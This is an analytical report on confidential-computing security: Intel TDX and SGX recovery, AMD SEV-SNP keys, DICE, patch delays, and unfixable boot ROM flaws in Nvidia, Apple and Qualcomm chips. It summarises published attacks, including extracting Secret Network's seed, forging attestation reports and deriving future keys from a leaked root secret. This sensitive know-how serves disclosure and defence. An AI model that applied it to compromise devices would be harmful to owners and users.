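Google and Intel found most of the flaws during a joint review in the second and third quarters of 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) covers version 1.5 of the module, which added the ability to move a running virtual machine to another computer and to nest one virtual machine inside another. Version 1.5 had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. The reviewers found five vulnerabilities. Four could leak the module's own confidential memory and scored between 4.1 and 4.4 on the industry's ten-point severity scale.

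The fifth flaw scored 7.9. A malicious host receiving a migrating virtual machine could make it arrive in debug mode, which gives the host complete access to the customer's memory. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its customers.

Intel (2026) listed these five flaws in an advisory, along with a sixth found by an Intel employee. A second advisory, for a memory-writing error in the module, also belongs to event 21. The flaws in the first advisory affected module versions up to 1.5.20 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers, fixed in 1.5.24, and versions up to 2.0.12 on most Xeon 6 models, fixed in 2.0.14. The fixed version for the Xeon 6 with efficiency cores is 1.5.25.

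Swidowski and colleagues report that Intel delivered updated modules to customers between September and December 2025. So for at least part of that winter, operators could patch their machines before verifiers had the signed data they needed to reject the old module. This order makes sense, because publishing the data would have alerted attackers to a serious vulnerability in the old module. On 10 February Intel released the new reference data to verifiers that request it early, while those that use the default setting receive it 12 months later.

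In event 21, unlike in the simple chain, updating the TDX module does not change the key that signs the proof. Intel's certification key depends on the processor's own versions and on the enclave that uses the key, and the module is part of neither. The report instead includes the module's SVN as a number. A vulnerable module cannot raise its own SVN, because the loader and the processor beneath it record the number when the module starts. The proof holds as long as those lower layers are sound, and the Google flaws seem to have been confined to the module. If a flaw had exposed the certification key, Intel would have had to raise the processor's SVN and move to a new key.

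Swidowski and colleagues also gave customers a workaround to use before the fix arrived. The most serious flaw affects only virtual machines that the host is allowed to migrate, and the attestation report includes that setting. Customers could therefore avoid the flaw on unpatched hosts by refusing any virtual machine with migration switched on.

A cloud company may move a virtual machine to an unpatched server after the customer has checked that it is running on a patched one. TDX handles this with a migration policy, which two helper virtual machines enforce by checking the SVNs at both ends before the move. If the policy allows old versions, the customer's earlier check does not guarantee that the virtual machine is still on a patched server.

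An UpToDate verdict also accounts only for the flaws known at the time. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) published another high-severity advisory for the TDX module, covering versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16. The vulnerable versions now include 1.5.24 and 2.0.14, which were the remedy six months earlier. Intel plans another TCB recovery for a separate flaw in Xeon 6 processors.

### AMD's versioned key

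*SGX.fail*, a paper on how SGX has fared in practice, described SGX as the only technology of its kind that could recover from a compromise, and said that AMD's SEV could not. That was a fair criticism of the original SEV, in which the chip's identity key stayed the same across firmware versions, but AMD changed this in SEV-SNP.

An SEV-SNP chip signs reports with its versioned chip endorsement key. The security processor derives this key from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of the chip's replaceable code. AMD's server issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and versions, so a chip that can derive only the key for SNP firmware 0x17 cannot produce a signature that matches the certificate for 0x18. A Milan customer can therefore put some trust in a report that shows the version number in AMD's bulletin.

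AMD leaves more of the judgement to the verifier. Intel signs a machine-readable list that software can use to reach a verdict, whereas AMD publishes minimum values in its security bulletins and customers have to put them into a policy. AMD's approach is simpler and leaves less room for a mistake like the one in event 19, but it depends on someone at each customer reading the bulletins.

### DICE: keys that depend on the code itself

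Caliptra and OpenTitan follow a different scheme, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which an industry standards body called the Trusted Computing Group developed. The hashes that these chips mix into their keys during boot play the part of AMD's version numbers. If S(0) is the root secret and h(i) is the hash of layer i, then

S(i) = F(S(i−1), h(i))

Each layer computes the secret for the layer above it, then hands over control without passing on its own secret. When the vendor fixes a layer, that layer and every layer above it get new secrets, so recovery needs no special step.

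How much a recovery achieves depends on which secret the attacker stole. In a chip with a boot ROM, a loader (layer 1) and a runtime (layer 2), an attacker who exploits the runtime can steal S(2). Updating the runtime is then enough, because the new runtime has a new hash and therefore a new S(2), which the attacker cannot compute without S(1). If he exploits the loader instead, he gets S(1). Updating only the runtime no longer helps, because the new runtime's hash is public and he can compute the new S(2) as F(S(1), h(2)). The vendor has to replace the loader, and if the attacker gets S(0), no update helps.

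In Intel's and AMD's schemes, the vendor's servers must issue a certificate for each chip at each new level. In a DICE chip, each layer signs a certificate for the next one, giving that layer's hash and often its SVN, and the vendor certifies only the first key at the factory. The vendor's servers therefore do not have to take part in each recovery, which is an advantage for equipment that is rarely online.

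With DICE, a verifier has to recognise the hash of every acceptable build, because a hash does not show whether one version is newer than another. Designers therefore add SVNs to the certificates. New firmware also cannot derive the old firmware's secrets, so it cannot open files sealed under them. To let data survive an update, designers have to seal it to a layer that does not change or add a version chain like Intel's.

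### Conditions for recovery

All of these schemes fail if an attacker obtains the root secret R, because he can then compute K(5), K(6) and every later key, and raising the SVN will not distinguish him from the chip. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that the researcher Mark Ermolov read the SGX root provisioning key out of a low-cost Celeron processor that Intel had discontinued years before. He had physical access to the machine and used flaws that, according to Intel, operators could have patched since 2017. Intel argues that his result has no relevance to current servers. That may be right, but TCB recovery still cannot restore trust in a chip whose root secret has leaked.

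The layer that derives the keys also has to work properly, including when it determines which version is running. If the signature check on updates fails, as it did in EntrySign, an attacker may be able to label his own code with the newest version number and receive the newest key. This is presumably one reason AMD raised the value for the SNP firmware, which runs on a separate processor, instead of asking customers to rely on the microcode number.

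Outsiders can only partly check this layer. Swidowski and colleagues could not review MCHECK, which runs as part of a microcode update and checks the machine's configuration for TDX, because they had no access to its closed-source code. Events 19 and 20 both included fixes to MCHECK.

Recovery also requires someone to keep certifying the new keys. If Intel stopped issuing certificates, a patched processor could still derive its new certification key, but verifiers would have no reason to believe the key was genuine. Intel eventually ends general support for each processor and then attaches a notice to the reference data. Some components depend on Intel's servers more directly. When the firmware of the management engine, a small separate processor in Intel systems, gets a higher SVN, the machine must contact Intel for new keys. This normally happens automatically, but it requires a connection.

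### Data that recovery leaves exposed

TCB recovery restores confidence only in what a chip does after it is patched. If an intruder read a hospital's patient records while the server ran version 5, he still has them after the server proves that it runs version 6. He also has any passwords, private keys or access tokens that were in memory. The hospital has to replace these itself, because an attestation under the new key doesn't show whether an old password was stolen.

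Researchers showed that Downfall could expose SGX sealing keys. A new SVN protects only the files that programs seal after the update. An updated program can open its old files and seal them again under the new key, but an attacker who has the old key can still open any copies he made earlier.

An attacker may not even need to have stolen the key before the patch. If nothing blocks the rollback, someone who controls the machine can reinstall the vulnerable version and exploit the flaw to obtain the key for the old files. A verifier would detect that the machine is out of date, but the attacker has no reason to contact one while he does this. He still cannot open files sealed under the new version, because the old version cannot derive their key. The owner's best protection for the old files is to reseal them and destroy every earlier copy, including backups, before anyone else can take one.

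## How long recovery takes in practice

TCB recovery lets a verifier refuse a chip that lacks the latest fix, but most services have to wait to do so until their users have had a chance to patch. Attackers can use the flaw while Intel writes the new microcode, the computer's maker builds it into a BIOS update, and the owner installs it.

### The wait for a patch

SGX treats the operating system as a possible attacker, so Intel cannot rely on it to keep the microcode current and has mostly delivered SGX fixes through computer and motherboard makers. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how long these companies take in *SGX.fail* (2022). They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI, and searched the files for microcode because the release notes were unreliable. Of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates they found, around 5,300 were the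 first on a particular product to fix one of six serious SGX flaws that Intel disclosed between 2018 and 2020.

The median maker took 52 days after disclosure to offer the fix on half of its products. HP was the fastest, with a median of 25 days, and Lenovo the slowest, with 125. Some product lines had the fix before the flaw became public, while others did not get it for many months. Even if every owner installs an update on the day it appears, a service that requires the fix 52 days after disclosure will turn away the owners of about half of the median maker's models.

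Real delays are probably longer, because the calculation leaves out products that never received a fix. Some of the measured delays may be too long, because makers sometimes delete old updates, which can make a fix look later than it was. Intel also released the microcode for one of the six flaws three months after acknowledging the problem, which added to the measured delay. The largest gap in the data is whether people installed the patches. Van Schaik and colleagues could not see which BIOS versions people were running, so they counted only the patches on offer. They suspected that many machines never got them, since owners usually install BIOS updates by hand, a failed update can damage the board, and the usual advice is to leave the BIOS alone unless an update is really necessary.

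Makers were slower with microcode in general. They took a median of 61 days to release a new version for Intel processors and 98 days for AMD, counted from its first appearance in anyone's BIOS update. Fixes for ordinary software come much faster. Li and colleagues, cited in *SGX.fail*, found that developers had a fix ready by the day of disclosure for 78.8% of the vulnerabilities studied.

Some fixes no longer have to pass through the computer's maker, because the operator can load the microcode from the operating system or replace the TDX module, in some cases without a restart. This helps cloud companies, which would otherwise have to move or interrupt their customers, but a recovery is not complete until its slowest fix is installed. Intel's list of recoveries 17 to 21 includes 16 advisories that affect fourth-generation Xeon servers, and operators could install the fixes for ten of them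 without a new BIOS. But three of the four recoveries that affected those servers included at least one fix that needed a new BIOS. The exception was recovery 21, which needed only a new TDX module.

### The flaws of August 2022

On 9 August 2022, researchers published ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in some recent Intel processors that let whoever controlled the machine read the contents of enclaves, including their keys. They had told Intel eight months earlier. Van Schaik and colleagues give the same disclosure date for MMIO Stale Data, a related group of flaws, but their reference list dates Intel's advisories on those flaws to June.

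Intel planned to start enforcing the fixes through its attestation service no later than 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. Two months after disclosure, the service was still reporting vulnerable machines as trusted, even though exploit code for ÆPIC Leak was public. Intel moved the date up to 29 November 2022 after van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, but enforcement for some popular servers and desktops did not start until January 2023.

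Intel also postponed enforcement of an earlier batch of updates that year. It had planned for its production service to require them from 19 July 2022, but deferred this because of feedback from partners and functional problems on some products, aiming to start no later than 18 April 2023. Intel said the problems did not make the fixes less effective. Such a delay can be justified, because enforcing an update that makes servers malfunction would penalise operators who installed it as instructed. But it also leaves every service that relies on the verdict exposed, including those that would have preferred to reject unpatched machines.

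### Secret Network

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps its transactions private. Its tokens had a total market value of about $150 million in October 2022. Each participating computer, or node, runs an enclave that holds a copy of the same master secret, the consensus seed, from which the network derives its decryption keys. A new node received the seed after showing, through Intel's attestation service, that it was a genuine and trusted SGX machine.

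Van Schaik and colleagues bought an inexpensive computer vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, registered it through the ordinary process, and extracted the seed. Registration did not require the deposit of about $35,000 that nodes needed to propose blocks of transactions. With the seed, they could have decrypted every private transaction since the network began, along with users' balances and transfer histories. They decrypted only their own transactions. They signed a message to prove they had held the key material, then destroyed it. The seed did not generally let them steal money. Secret's documentation had said that a failure of SGX would compromise the network's privacy but not its integrity, and had treated such attacks as largely confined to laboratories.

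The developers stopped registering new nodes on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem. According to the researchers' website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (SGX.Fail), this ended the critical period, which had lasted eight weeks. An attacker who registered a node during those weeks could still extract the seed afterwards, because the machine kept an encrypted copy. Updating the machine would not reliably prevent this, since an owner who can roll back the microcode can also recover the old sealing key.

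Secret's developers used the network's registration records to estimate that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. SGX.Fail warns that a careful attacker could have avoided leaving a record. So nobody can say whether the seed leaked before the researchers took it. Secret began work on a way to change the seed, which would protect new transactions but could not restore the privacy of old ones, because anyone could have copied the encrypted records from the public blockchain.

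### PowerDVD

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It kept the discs' decryption keys in an SGX enclave to stop the PC's owner, the potential adversary in this case, from copying them.

CyberLink's server gave disc keys to machines whose attestation status was out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, a flaw public since 2018, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched Intel laptop processor from 2015. With that key they could sign a report falsely stating that CyberLink's enclave was running inside SGX when it was running as an ordinary program. The server could not detect this and sent the keys. The researchers then played an unmodified disc in a free video player on a Linux machine without SGX.

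CyberLink probably accepted old machines because SGX had already limited the number of PCs that could run the product, and a strict policy would have shut out paying customers until they updated their BIOS, which they could do only if their PC's maker had released an update. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting outdated machines and did not suggest refusing them. They recommended giving small groups of users different keys, so that CyberLink could trace a pirated film to a group and cancel that group's key for future discs. This would limit the damage from a leak without depending on anyone to patch.

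Secret could stop admitting nodes for a month because its existing nodes kept the network running. A film player that rejected its customers for two months after every SGX flaw would soon lose most of them. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that developers should prepare for further flaws. They think a service should stop giving secrets to affected machines as soon as a flaw becomes public, and should have a way to replace the secrets it has already given out. They also suggest that Intel could deliver microcode through its management engine, bypassing the board makers. This would remove one source of delay, but they leave the many difficulties to future work.

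### A year's grace by default

Since 2022, Intel has given verifiers more choice about when to enforce a fix, but has made the default delay much longer. Intel's *Quote Verification Grace Periods*, updated in August 2023, put the normal delay between a flaw's disclosure and the new reference data at six to eight weeks. Beekman (2025), writing for Fortanix in *Act now*, reported that the delay grew to as much as six months with the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months with the November 2024 recovery. As in recovery 21, a verifier gets the new data on the day of disclosure only by requesting it.

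| Recovery | Disclosure and early data | Default data |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Recoveries now arrive more than once a year, so the default data can be several recoveries behind. From 10 February to 13 May 2026, a verifier using the default data checked machines against recovery 18 and ignored the next three. It could have given its best result to a TDX server running the module with the migration flaw that Google and Intel found. The default data will not require the fix for that flaw until February 2027.

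For a while, a verifier that checked only Intel's signature could not tell which edition of the data it had, because the signature on the old edition remained valid alongside the signature on the new one. Beekman points out that a cloud company could therefore have delayed its security updates for a year without its customers being able to detect it. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of edition numbers. A verifier can now compare its edition with the newest and reject one that is too old. Fortanix sells verification software, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, but Intel's dates support Beekman's account.

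Verifiers that find a year too long and immediate enforcement too strict can choose something in between by requesting the data for a particular recovery. Scott_R_Intel explains this option in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, where Intel presents the whole arrangement as the customer's choice. Reference data usually expires after about 30 days, but Intel's verification library lets verifiers ignore the expiry date if they want to be more lenient than the default.

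Intel's concern about cutting off users who have not yet patched is reasonable, particularly when they need a BIOS update that may not exist. But a year is far longer than the 52-day median, and cloud companies sometimes receive fixes before disclosure, as they did for recovery 21. The default is better for operators than for their customers. A hospital that sends records to a cloud server would probably not choose to accept a known flaw for a year, but it may be doing so because nobody changed the default.

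### When support ends

Whether a processor can prove that it is patched also depends on how long its vendor supports it. Intel retires its processors in two stages. After the End of Servicing Updates date, Intel stops providing updates to the broad market but may continue them for a fee. After the End of Servicing Lifetime date, Intel no longer assesses the processor for vulnerabilities. From the next TCB recovery onwards, the processor cannot receive a positive verdict under Intel's reference data.

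This excludes a chip because of its age, whether or not anyone has found an unpatched flaw in it. Even an owner who installed every update can no longer prove it. The policy makes sense, since Intel cannot vouch for a processor it has stopped examining. But the exclusion takes effect only at the next recovery, and then only for verifiers that ask for the newest data. A verifier using the default may keep accepting the chip for another year.

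Intel can also retire the attestation service, as it did on 2 April 2025 for its older anonymous scheme, EPID, which both Secret and PowerDVD had used in 2022. As of October 2022, every SGX-capable consumer processor and Xeon E server chip supported EPID, whereas the larger Xeon Scalable servers had moved to the newer scheme with their third generation. Intel recommended that services switch to its newer alternatives, and noted that many of the processors that had used EPID were already past their servicing lifetime. Any machine that could attest only through EPID lost the ability to attest that day, even if its owner had maintained it well. Intel also expects to stop updating its SGX software for Windows by the end of 2026, while its Linux versions continue.

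The end of support matters mainly to owners who need other people to trust the machine, rather than to those who only need it to compute.

### Who has a reason to patch

Secret's developers began readmitting nodes to the network in November 2022. They started with nodes whose processors did not have the flaw and later, once Intel's service could confirm the update, admitted vulnerable ones with patched microcode. Operators of vulnerable machines therefore had to install the patch to rejoin. PowerDVD users had no such reason to patch, because their discs played without it.

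The verifier's incentives also matter. CyberLink would have lost customers by enforcing a strict policy, while much of the loss from a lenient one fell on the film studios whose discs people could copy. A verifier in that position is likely to be lenient. Stricter enforcement may therefore depend on the party that bears the loss setting the policy or making the verifier pay for its mistakes.

A hostile owner can exploit a lenient verifier by deliberately keeping a machine unpatched, as the researchers did with their old laptop, and using it to obtain secrets meant only for safe chips. A grace period limits how long he can do this, but he needs to succeed only once. If he obtains next year's disc keys or an AI model's weights a week before enforcement begins, he can keep them, install the patch and pass every later check.

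Enforcement has more effect on an owner who needs something new from the verifier every month, because he must patch to get it. An owner who needs nothing more can refuse to patch. A lease that expires unless the chip obtains a new one would create a recurring need by design.

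## Flaws in boot ROM and fixed circuitry

The EntrySign repair and TCB recovery both require an earlier layer that is sound or that the vendor can replace. No code runs before the boot ROM, so a vendor who finds a flaw there has no earlier code to change.

### Why manufacturers make the first code permanent

MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, explains that secure boot, key storage and firmware measurement often rely on a root of trust that nobody can alter. If a machine kept the first code it runs in ordinary flash memory, an intruder who gained full control once could rewrite the code that checks everything else, and reinstalling the operating system would not remove the intruder. If that first code is fixed in silicon, a chip that loses power starts again from exactly what the manufacturer put there.

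Manufacturers cannot correct mistakes in code or keys that are fixed in hardware. MITRE gives the example of the Siemens S7-1500, a family of industrial controllers in which a separate security chip protects the firmware. Every controller carries the same key material, so an attacker can use the security chip from one unit to produce tampered firmware that another will accept. Siemens cannot withdraw these keys because they are part of the hardware. In such cases, according to MITRE, owners may have to replace the devices.

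### Small code or patchable code

The manufacturer has to get every function in the ROM right before the chip is made, which is a strong reason to keep the ROM small. Ideally it would check one signature and start the next piece of code. But a recovery mode is hard to leave out, because if the firmware in flash is damaged, the chip needs a way to accept a replacement over a cable, and only the ROM is sure to be available. The recovery code has to handle USB traffic from whatever machine is connected, before any other protection is running. The Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm flaws described below are all exposed through a recovery mode.

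The alternative is to make the ROM patchable. MITRE describes two ways to do this and rates both as only moderately effective. The ROM can load a signed patch at each boot, or the manufacturer can burn the patch into fuses. Nvidia's Tegra X1, a processor for consoles and embedded devices, uses fuses. According to SwitchBrew's *Fuses*, a page on a Nintendo Switch wiki, the ROM reads the patch data early in the boot and sets up a circuit that overrides what the ROM returns. For example, if an instruction compares two lengths wrongly, the circuit can supply a corrected instruction whenever the processor fetches that address, though the faulty one remains in the silicon.

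Nvidia and its customers can write to the patch fuses only in the factory. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail* repeats a forum explanation that burning one more fuse prevents any further writing to them. Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable* quotes Katherine Temkin, who reported the Tegra flaw to Nvidia, giving the same reason why nobody could patch the units already sold.

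Manufacturers have a good reason to disable ROM patching before sale, since anyone who could write a patch could permanently remove the signature check. To keep patching open after sale, the ROM would have to authenticate every patch, and a bug in that check would arguably be worse than having no patches. Some designs allow patches in the field, as MITRE notes, but a hostile owner can decline to install them.

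Nvidia treats the version counter for some of its firmware similarly. It burns this "ratchet level" into fuses on its production line, and software cannot change it afterwards. When Nvidia raises the level after a serious flaw, only newly made chips receive the higher number. One advantage is that the factory writes the number once, so it can use ordinary binary, which lets four fuses hold any level up to 15 instead of only up to 4.

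### Nvidia's Tegra X1

The Tegra X1 is the main chip of the Nintendo Switch games console, and Cisco used it in video-conferencing equipment. On 24 April 2018 researchers published a flaw in its ROM's recovery mode. The flaw's entry in the American government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, covers some Tegra processors released before 2016. An attacker needs access to the device's USB port and a way to force the device into recovery mode. In its *Security Notice* (2018), Nvidia stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely and said it knew of no malicious use.

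Temkin reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the flaw gives an attacker control before the chip has locked anything down, which compromises the whole root of trust and lets the attacker read secrets out of the fuses. fail0verflow, another hacking group, wrote in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that an attacker can extract every cryptographic key and the boot ROM itself.

Restarting the device restores the normal boot, so the attacker has to repeat the exploit over USB after every restart to regain control. But any keys he has already copied remain compromised.

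Nintendo's remedy reached only new consoles. By July 2018 some Switches in shops were no longer vulnerable, according to the hacker SciresM, whose findings appear in *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new more hack proof Switch hardware* (2018). He suspected that the factory had started burning a ROM patch into the fuses. His inference is plausible, because a fuse patch would let the manufacturer correct new units within three months without redesigning the ROM.

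Toradex, which sells small computer modules for use inside other products, listed several Tegra modules as possibly affected and planned no action. Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) states that the flaw matters only to customers who use secure boot, which makes the chip reject unsigned software.

### Apple's A12 and A13

In 2019, a researcher released checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in iPhones up to the iPhone X. *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official* (Afonin, 2022) describes a tool based on checkm8 that Afonin's company, Elcomsoft, sells to forensic examiners. The tool supported 76 Apple devices. It runs entirely in RAM and leaves the phone's storage unchanged.

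Checkm8 does not affect the Secure Enclave, a separate processor in most of these phones that protects the keys to the user's data. Without the passcode, an examiner can read the call history, account list, unsent drafts and some location data, but cannot decrypt most of the rest. The iPhone 4, 4s, 5 and 5c have no Secure Enclave, so an examiner who exploits the same kind of boot ROM flaw on those models can recover the passcode and all the data it protects.

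Apple could not change the ROM, but it could update the enclave's software. Elcomsoft explains that when a phone starts in DFU, its recovery mode, the enclave disables the keys that decrypt user data. On the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, examiners could at first avoid this by removing the passcode beforehand. In iOS 16, Apple blocked this workaround on any phone whose owner had set a passcode since its last clean restore. Afonin reports that Apple made the change days before the release and that it broke his company's nearly finished tool. Apple's measures were weaker on the iPhone 7, where Elcomsoft found a way to bypass an earlier version of them.

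On 18 June 2026 the research firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a similar exploit for chips that checkm8 does not affect. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the firm coordinated the disclosure with Apple. The affected chips, from 2018 and 2019, include the A12 and A13 in the iPhone XS, XR and 11, and the S4 and S5 in Apple Watches. 9to5Mac also lists the iPad Air 3, iPad mini 5 and iPad 8 as affected. Every iPhone from the iPhone 4 to the iPhone 11 now has a public boot ROM exploit.

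An attacker needs physical access to the device, which must be in DFU mode with special hardware plugged into its USB port. The exploit then takes less than two seconds and lets the attacker load unsigned firmware or lower the device's security level. It corrupts the ROM's working memory but doesn't change the ROM itself, so a full power-off should restore the normal signature checks.

Part of the flaw is in fixed circuitry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, the USB controller can be made to write outside its assigned memory. On the A12 and A13, the ROM also misconfigured the unit that should have confined those writes. The older A11 is not affected in the same way, because its USB code resets the controller's address after each packet. The A14 and later chips appear to set up the confining unit correctly. Correct code can therefore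 make a circuit bug harmless, but on the A12 and A13 the code that needed correcting was also in the ROM.

Apple told SecurityWeek (*New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*) that the exploit does not bypass data protection, and that newer devices and all Macs are unaffected. Paradigm Shift agrees that the exploit does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, but warns that control of the boot opens wider routes for attacking it. Apple's assurance therefore describes only the enclave's current state, and people are working on attacking it. Less than a month after the exploit was published, Elcomsoft announced in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) that it was adding the exploit to its products.

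### Qualcomm's phone and modem chips

The security company Kaspersky reported a boot ROM flaw to Qualcomm in March 2025 and published it in April 2026. Kaspersky ICS CERT's advisory *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) lists seven affected chip series. According to the advisory, an attacker needs physical access, but could then bypass secure boot and run their own code with the highest privileges. One of the chips is used in many budget smartphones and another in car control units. The researchers worked mostly on the MDM9207, a modem chip used in industrial equipment, health monitors and payment terminals, among other products.

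The flaw is in the recovery mode that repair shops use to revive dead phones. Kaspersky (2026) estimates that an attacker needs only a few minutes with the device, and notes that the attack could also happen before the device reaches its buyer.

The MDM9207 has a main processor and a separate modem processor, each with its own boot ROM and signature check. In *Qualcomm BootROM*, the slides of their conference talk, Kozlov and Anufrienko list four security assumptions about the chip and show that all four fail. The main processor controls how the modem starts, so once they controlled the main processor, they could reach the modem's protected memory, copy its ROM and make it run unverified code. They also made the chip misread its fuses and enabled debugging on both processors. A design that relies on fuses for a version counter or a "debugging off" setting could presumably be made to misread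 them in the same way.

Kaspersky's researchers could not confirm that malicious code would survive in permanent storage. Even so, an ordinary restart is not enough to remove it, because a compromised device can fake a restart. The owner has to cut the power completely, which on a phone with a sealed battery means letting the battery drain completely.

Qualcomm acknowledged the flaw in April 2025 and included it in its May 2026 security bulletin. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) reports that Qualcomm promised to make future chips without the flaw, and that existing devices cannot be fixed. Kozlov and Anufrienko advised owners to physically replace the chips.

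### Whether such a chip can be trusted again

All three exploits require physical access to the device, so a chip with one of these flaws can still be trusted in some settings. An office whose phones stay with their users, and whose equipment stays in locked rooms, gets almost the same protection from secure boot as it did before the disclosure. If a remote intruder writes malicious firmware to the flash, it should still fail the signature check at the next boot.

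Once an affected device has been in other hands, such as at an unfamiliar repair shop, its owner can no longer rely on secure boot as evidence that nobody tampered with it. Cutting the power removes code that exists only in memory, but an attacker with full control may have copied keys or burned fuses, and neither can be undone.

Verified boot permanently stops protecting against anyone who keeps the device. The Switch's owner has the console, the cable and the exploit, so he can start any software for as long as the hardware works. He can therefore escape any rule enforced only by software that the ROM was supposed to verify.

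Confidentiality can survive if a separate processor holds the keys, but the Qualcomm case suggests that giving that processor its own ROM is not enough. Qualcomm's modem processor had one, and the main processor could still make it skip its checks. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how the enclave also depends on the main processor, which sends it its operating system and whose boot software assigns it a region of memory. But the enclave encrypts and authenticates that memory and checks the operating system's signature itself, and its hardware keys are never visible even to its own software. The comparison is imperfect because Qualcomm's modem was not designed to protect user secrets.

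A separate processor can also enforce a rule against the person holding the device. Some A12 devices, and all Apple devices first released since autumn 2020, have a storage component that counts passcode guesses and erases the protected data after too many (ten on an iPhone). Someone who has seized such a device and controls its main processor still cannot reset the count from there. This is about the best evidence from consumer devices that a control can keep working despite a boot ROM flaw when the person holding the device is the attacker. The protection depends on the enclave and the storage component having no comparable flaw.

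### What a verifier can still learn

A verifier can require newer firmware but not a newer boot ROM, because updates cannot change the boot ROM. Where the chip stores its attestation key determines what the verifier can learn from an attestation.

| What the attacker has | What a correctly signed report still shows |
|---|---|
| Control of the main processor's boot, while a separate sound processor holds the key | The chip is genuine, and the separate processor runs a certain software version |
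| Control of the boot ROM that starts the chain of measurements | The signer has, or once had, access to a genuine chip |
| A copy of the root secret | Somebody, at some time, obtained the secret of a genuine chip |

Apple's services can still make a limited check of the kind in the first row. The enclave derives certain keys from the chip's unique secret and a hash of the enclave's operating system, and Apple uses these keys to verify which version of that system is running when a device makes certain requests. From the A13 onwards, a separate monitor computes the hash, which is meant to keep the check reliable even if the enclave's boot ROM has a flaw. The check does not cover the main processor, so a tampered iPhone could pass along requests that the enclave answers correctly, and Apple could not tell what software had sent them.

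The second row covers DICE designs like Caliptra, in which the boot ROM supplies the first hash. An attacker who controls the ROM while it runs could therefore supply the hash of approved firmware but load their own. The chip would then produce the same keys and certificates as if it had loaded the approved firmware.

In the second and third rows, a verifier can still identify the chip's model from its certificates, but it cannot distinguish a compromised chip from an intact one, so it has to decide about the model as a whole. It may reasonably keep accepting the model in a payment terminal in a guarded room, relying on the guard rather than the chip's report, but it should not accept the model in a device that an adversary holds.

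### Containing a flaw that nobody can fix

On 20 June 2018, eight weeks after the Tegra disclosure, Cisco (2018) released an update for its affected conferencing units that permanently disabled the recovery mode. The flaw stayed in the ROM, but the update closed the only known way to reach it. Reinstalling older software did not restore the recovery mode, which suggests that the update burned a fuse, although Cisco does not explain the mechanism. The update shows that fail0verflow's claim about the Switch, that every existing unit was vulnerable forever, does not hold for every product with the same chip.

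After the update, Cisco can presumably no longer use the recovery mode to revive a unit with damaged firmware. The update also came too late for any unit whose keys somebody had already copied. Cisco pushed it to the units it managed through the cloud, which received it when they next came online, and its customers had no obvious reason to object. Many Switch owners, by contrast, wanted the flaw because it let them run their own software or pirated games, and they would have avoided such an update. An irreversible fix does have one advantage with reluctant owners, who have to install it only once.

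Software on a separate processor can also limit the damage from a boot ROM flaw, as Apple's did in iOS 16. Ordinary updates help a little too. Kaspersky recommends them for the Qualcomm devices because they fix flaws in higher layers of software that an attacker could combine with the one in the ROM.

**Physical custody.** All three flaws need a cable, so controlling who can reach the device prevents their use. Kaspersky advises organisations to maintain this control during supply, maintenance and decommissioning as well as in daily use. It advises individuals to use authorised repairers and not to leave devices unattended. An organisation can do this without the vendor's cooperation, and a datacenter with locked racks already has most of the control it needs. Physical custody does not protect against the datacenter's own operator.

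A manufacturer can correct the flaw in a revised chip, which protects people who buy afterwards. Apple's A14 avoided the usbliter8 flaw years before Paradigm Shift published it, and Nintendo seems to have corrected new consoles within three months. A verifier can tell the new chips apart and accept only those if the manufacturer gives them different certificates or if, as in OpenTitan, the chip's first key depends on a hash of its ROM. The old chips continue to work and are the better choice for buyers who want to escape the manufacturer's rules.

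## Leaked device secrets, new keys and replacement

A boot ROM flaw affects every chip of a model, but an attacker still needs access to a particular chip to take its secrets. Once the attacker has copied the root secret, they can use it on any computer without the chip, and no update to the chip can change the copy.

### Why a higher version number does not help

The root secret sits above the whole key chain, so someone who has it can compute the key for every security version.

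On AMD's SEV-SNP processors this takes very little work. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) reconstructed how a chip computes its versioned key. The chip derives a 48-byte secret, s(255), from its fuses, then follows the key chain described earlier, with SHA-384 as the hash function and 255 as the highest version.

The chip then adds a fixed prefix, hashes once more, and uses the result as the start of the next component's chain. The version string has eight one-byte slots, and AMD used four of them, which allows about 4.3 billion version combinations. Someone who has s(255) can compute the key for any combination with at most about 2,000 hashes, which should take a laptop a few milliseconds.

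Shen and Qin point out that an attacker who has the root secret can forge reports even for firmware versions that AMD has not yet released. The attacker can compute the key for next year's firmware today, and when AMD begins to certify that version, its certificate will match the key he already has.

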